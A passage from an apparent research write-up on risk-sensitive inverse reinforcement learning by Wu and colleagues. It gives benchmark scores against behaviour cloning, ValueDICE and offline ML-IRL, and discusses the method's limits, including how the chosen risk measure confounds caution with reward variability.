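| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
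| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |

The results suggest that assuming risk neutrality worsens performance when the demonstrator is cautious. However, the comparison favours the new method because the demonstrators, like the method, maximised an average of their worst outcomes. Offline ML-IRL was also at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues had trained its transition model on data from risk-neutral behaviour. They report that the exact risk measure matters little as long as it isn't too far from the demonstrator's preferences.

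The method doesn't recover a risk attitude, because the observer chooses the risk measure before learning begins. Wu and colleagues leave learning the measure from demonstrations to future work. The measure affects what the observer infers about the reward. Suppose the random goal's reward has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Someone who judges it by the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes values it at −1.06. Someone who judges it by the average of its worst half would give it the same value if the standard deviation were 2.59. If someone avoids the goal, the observer can't tell from that choice whether the reward is more variable or the person is more cautious.
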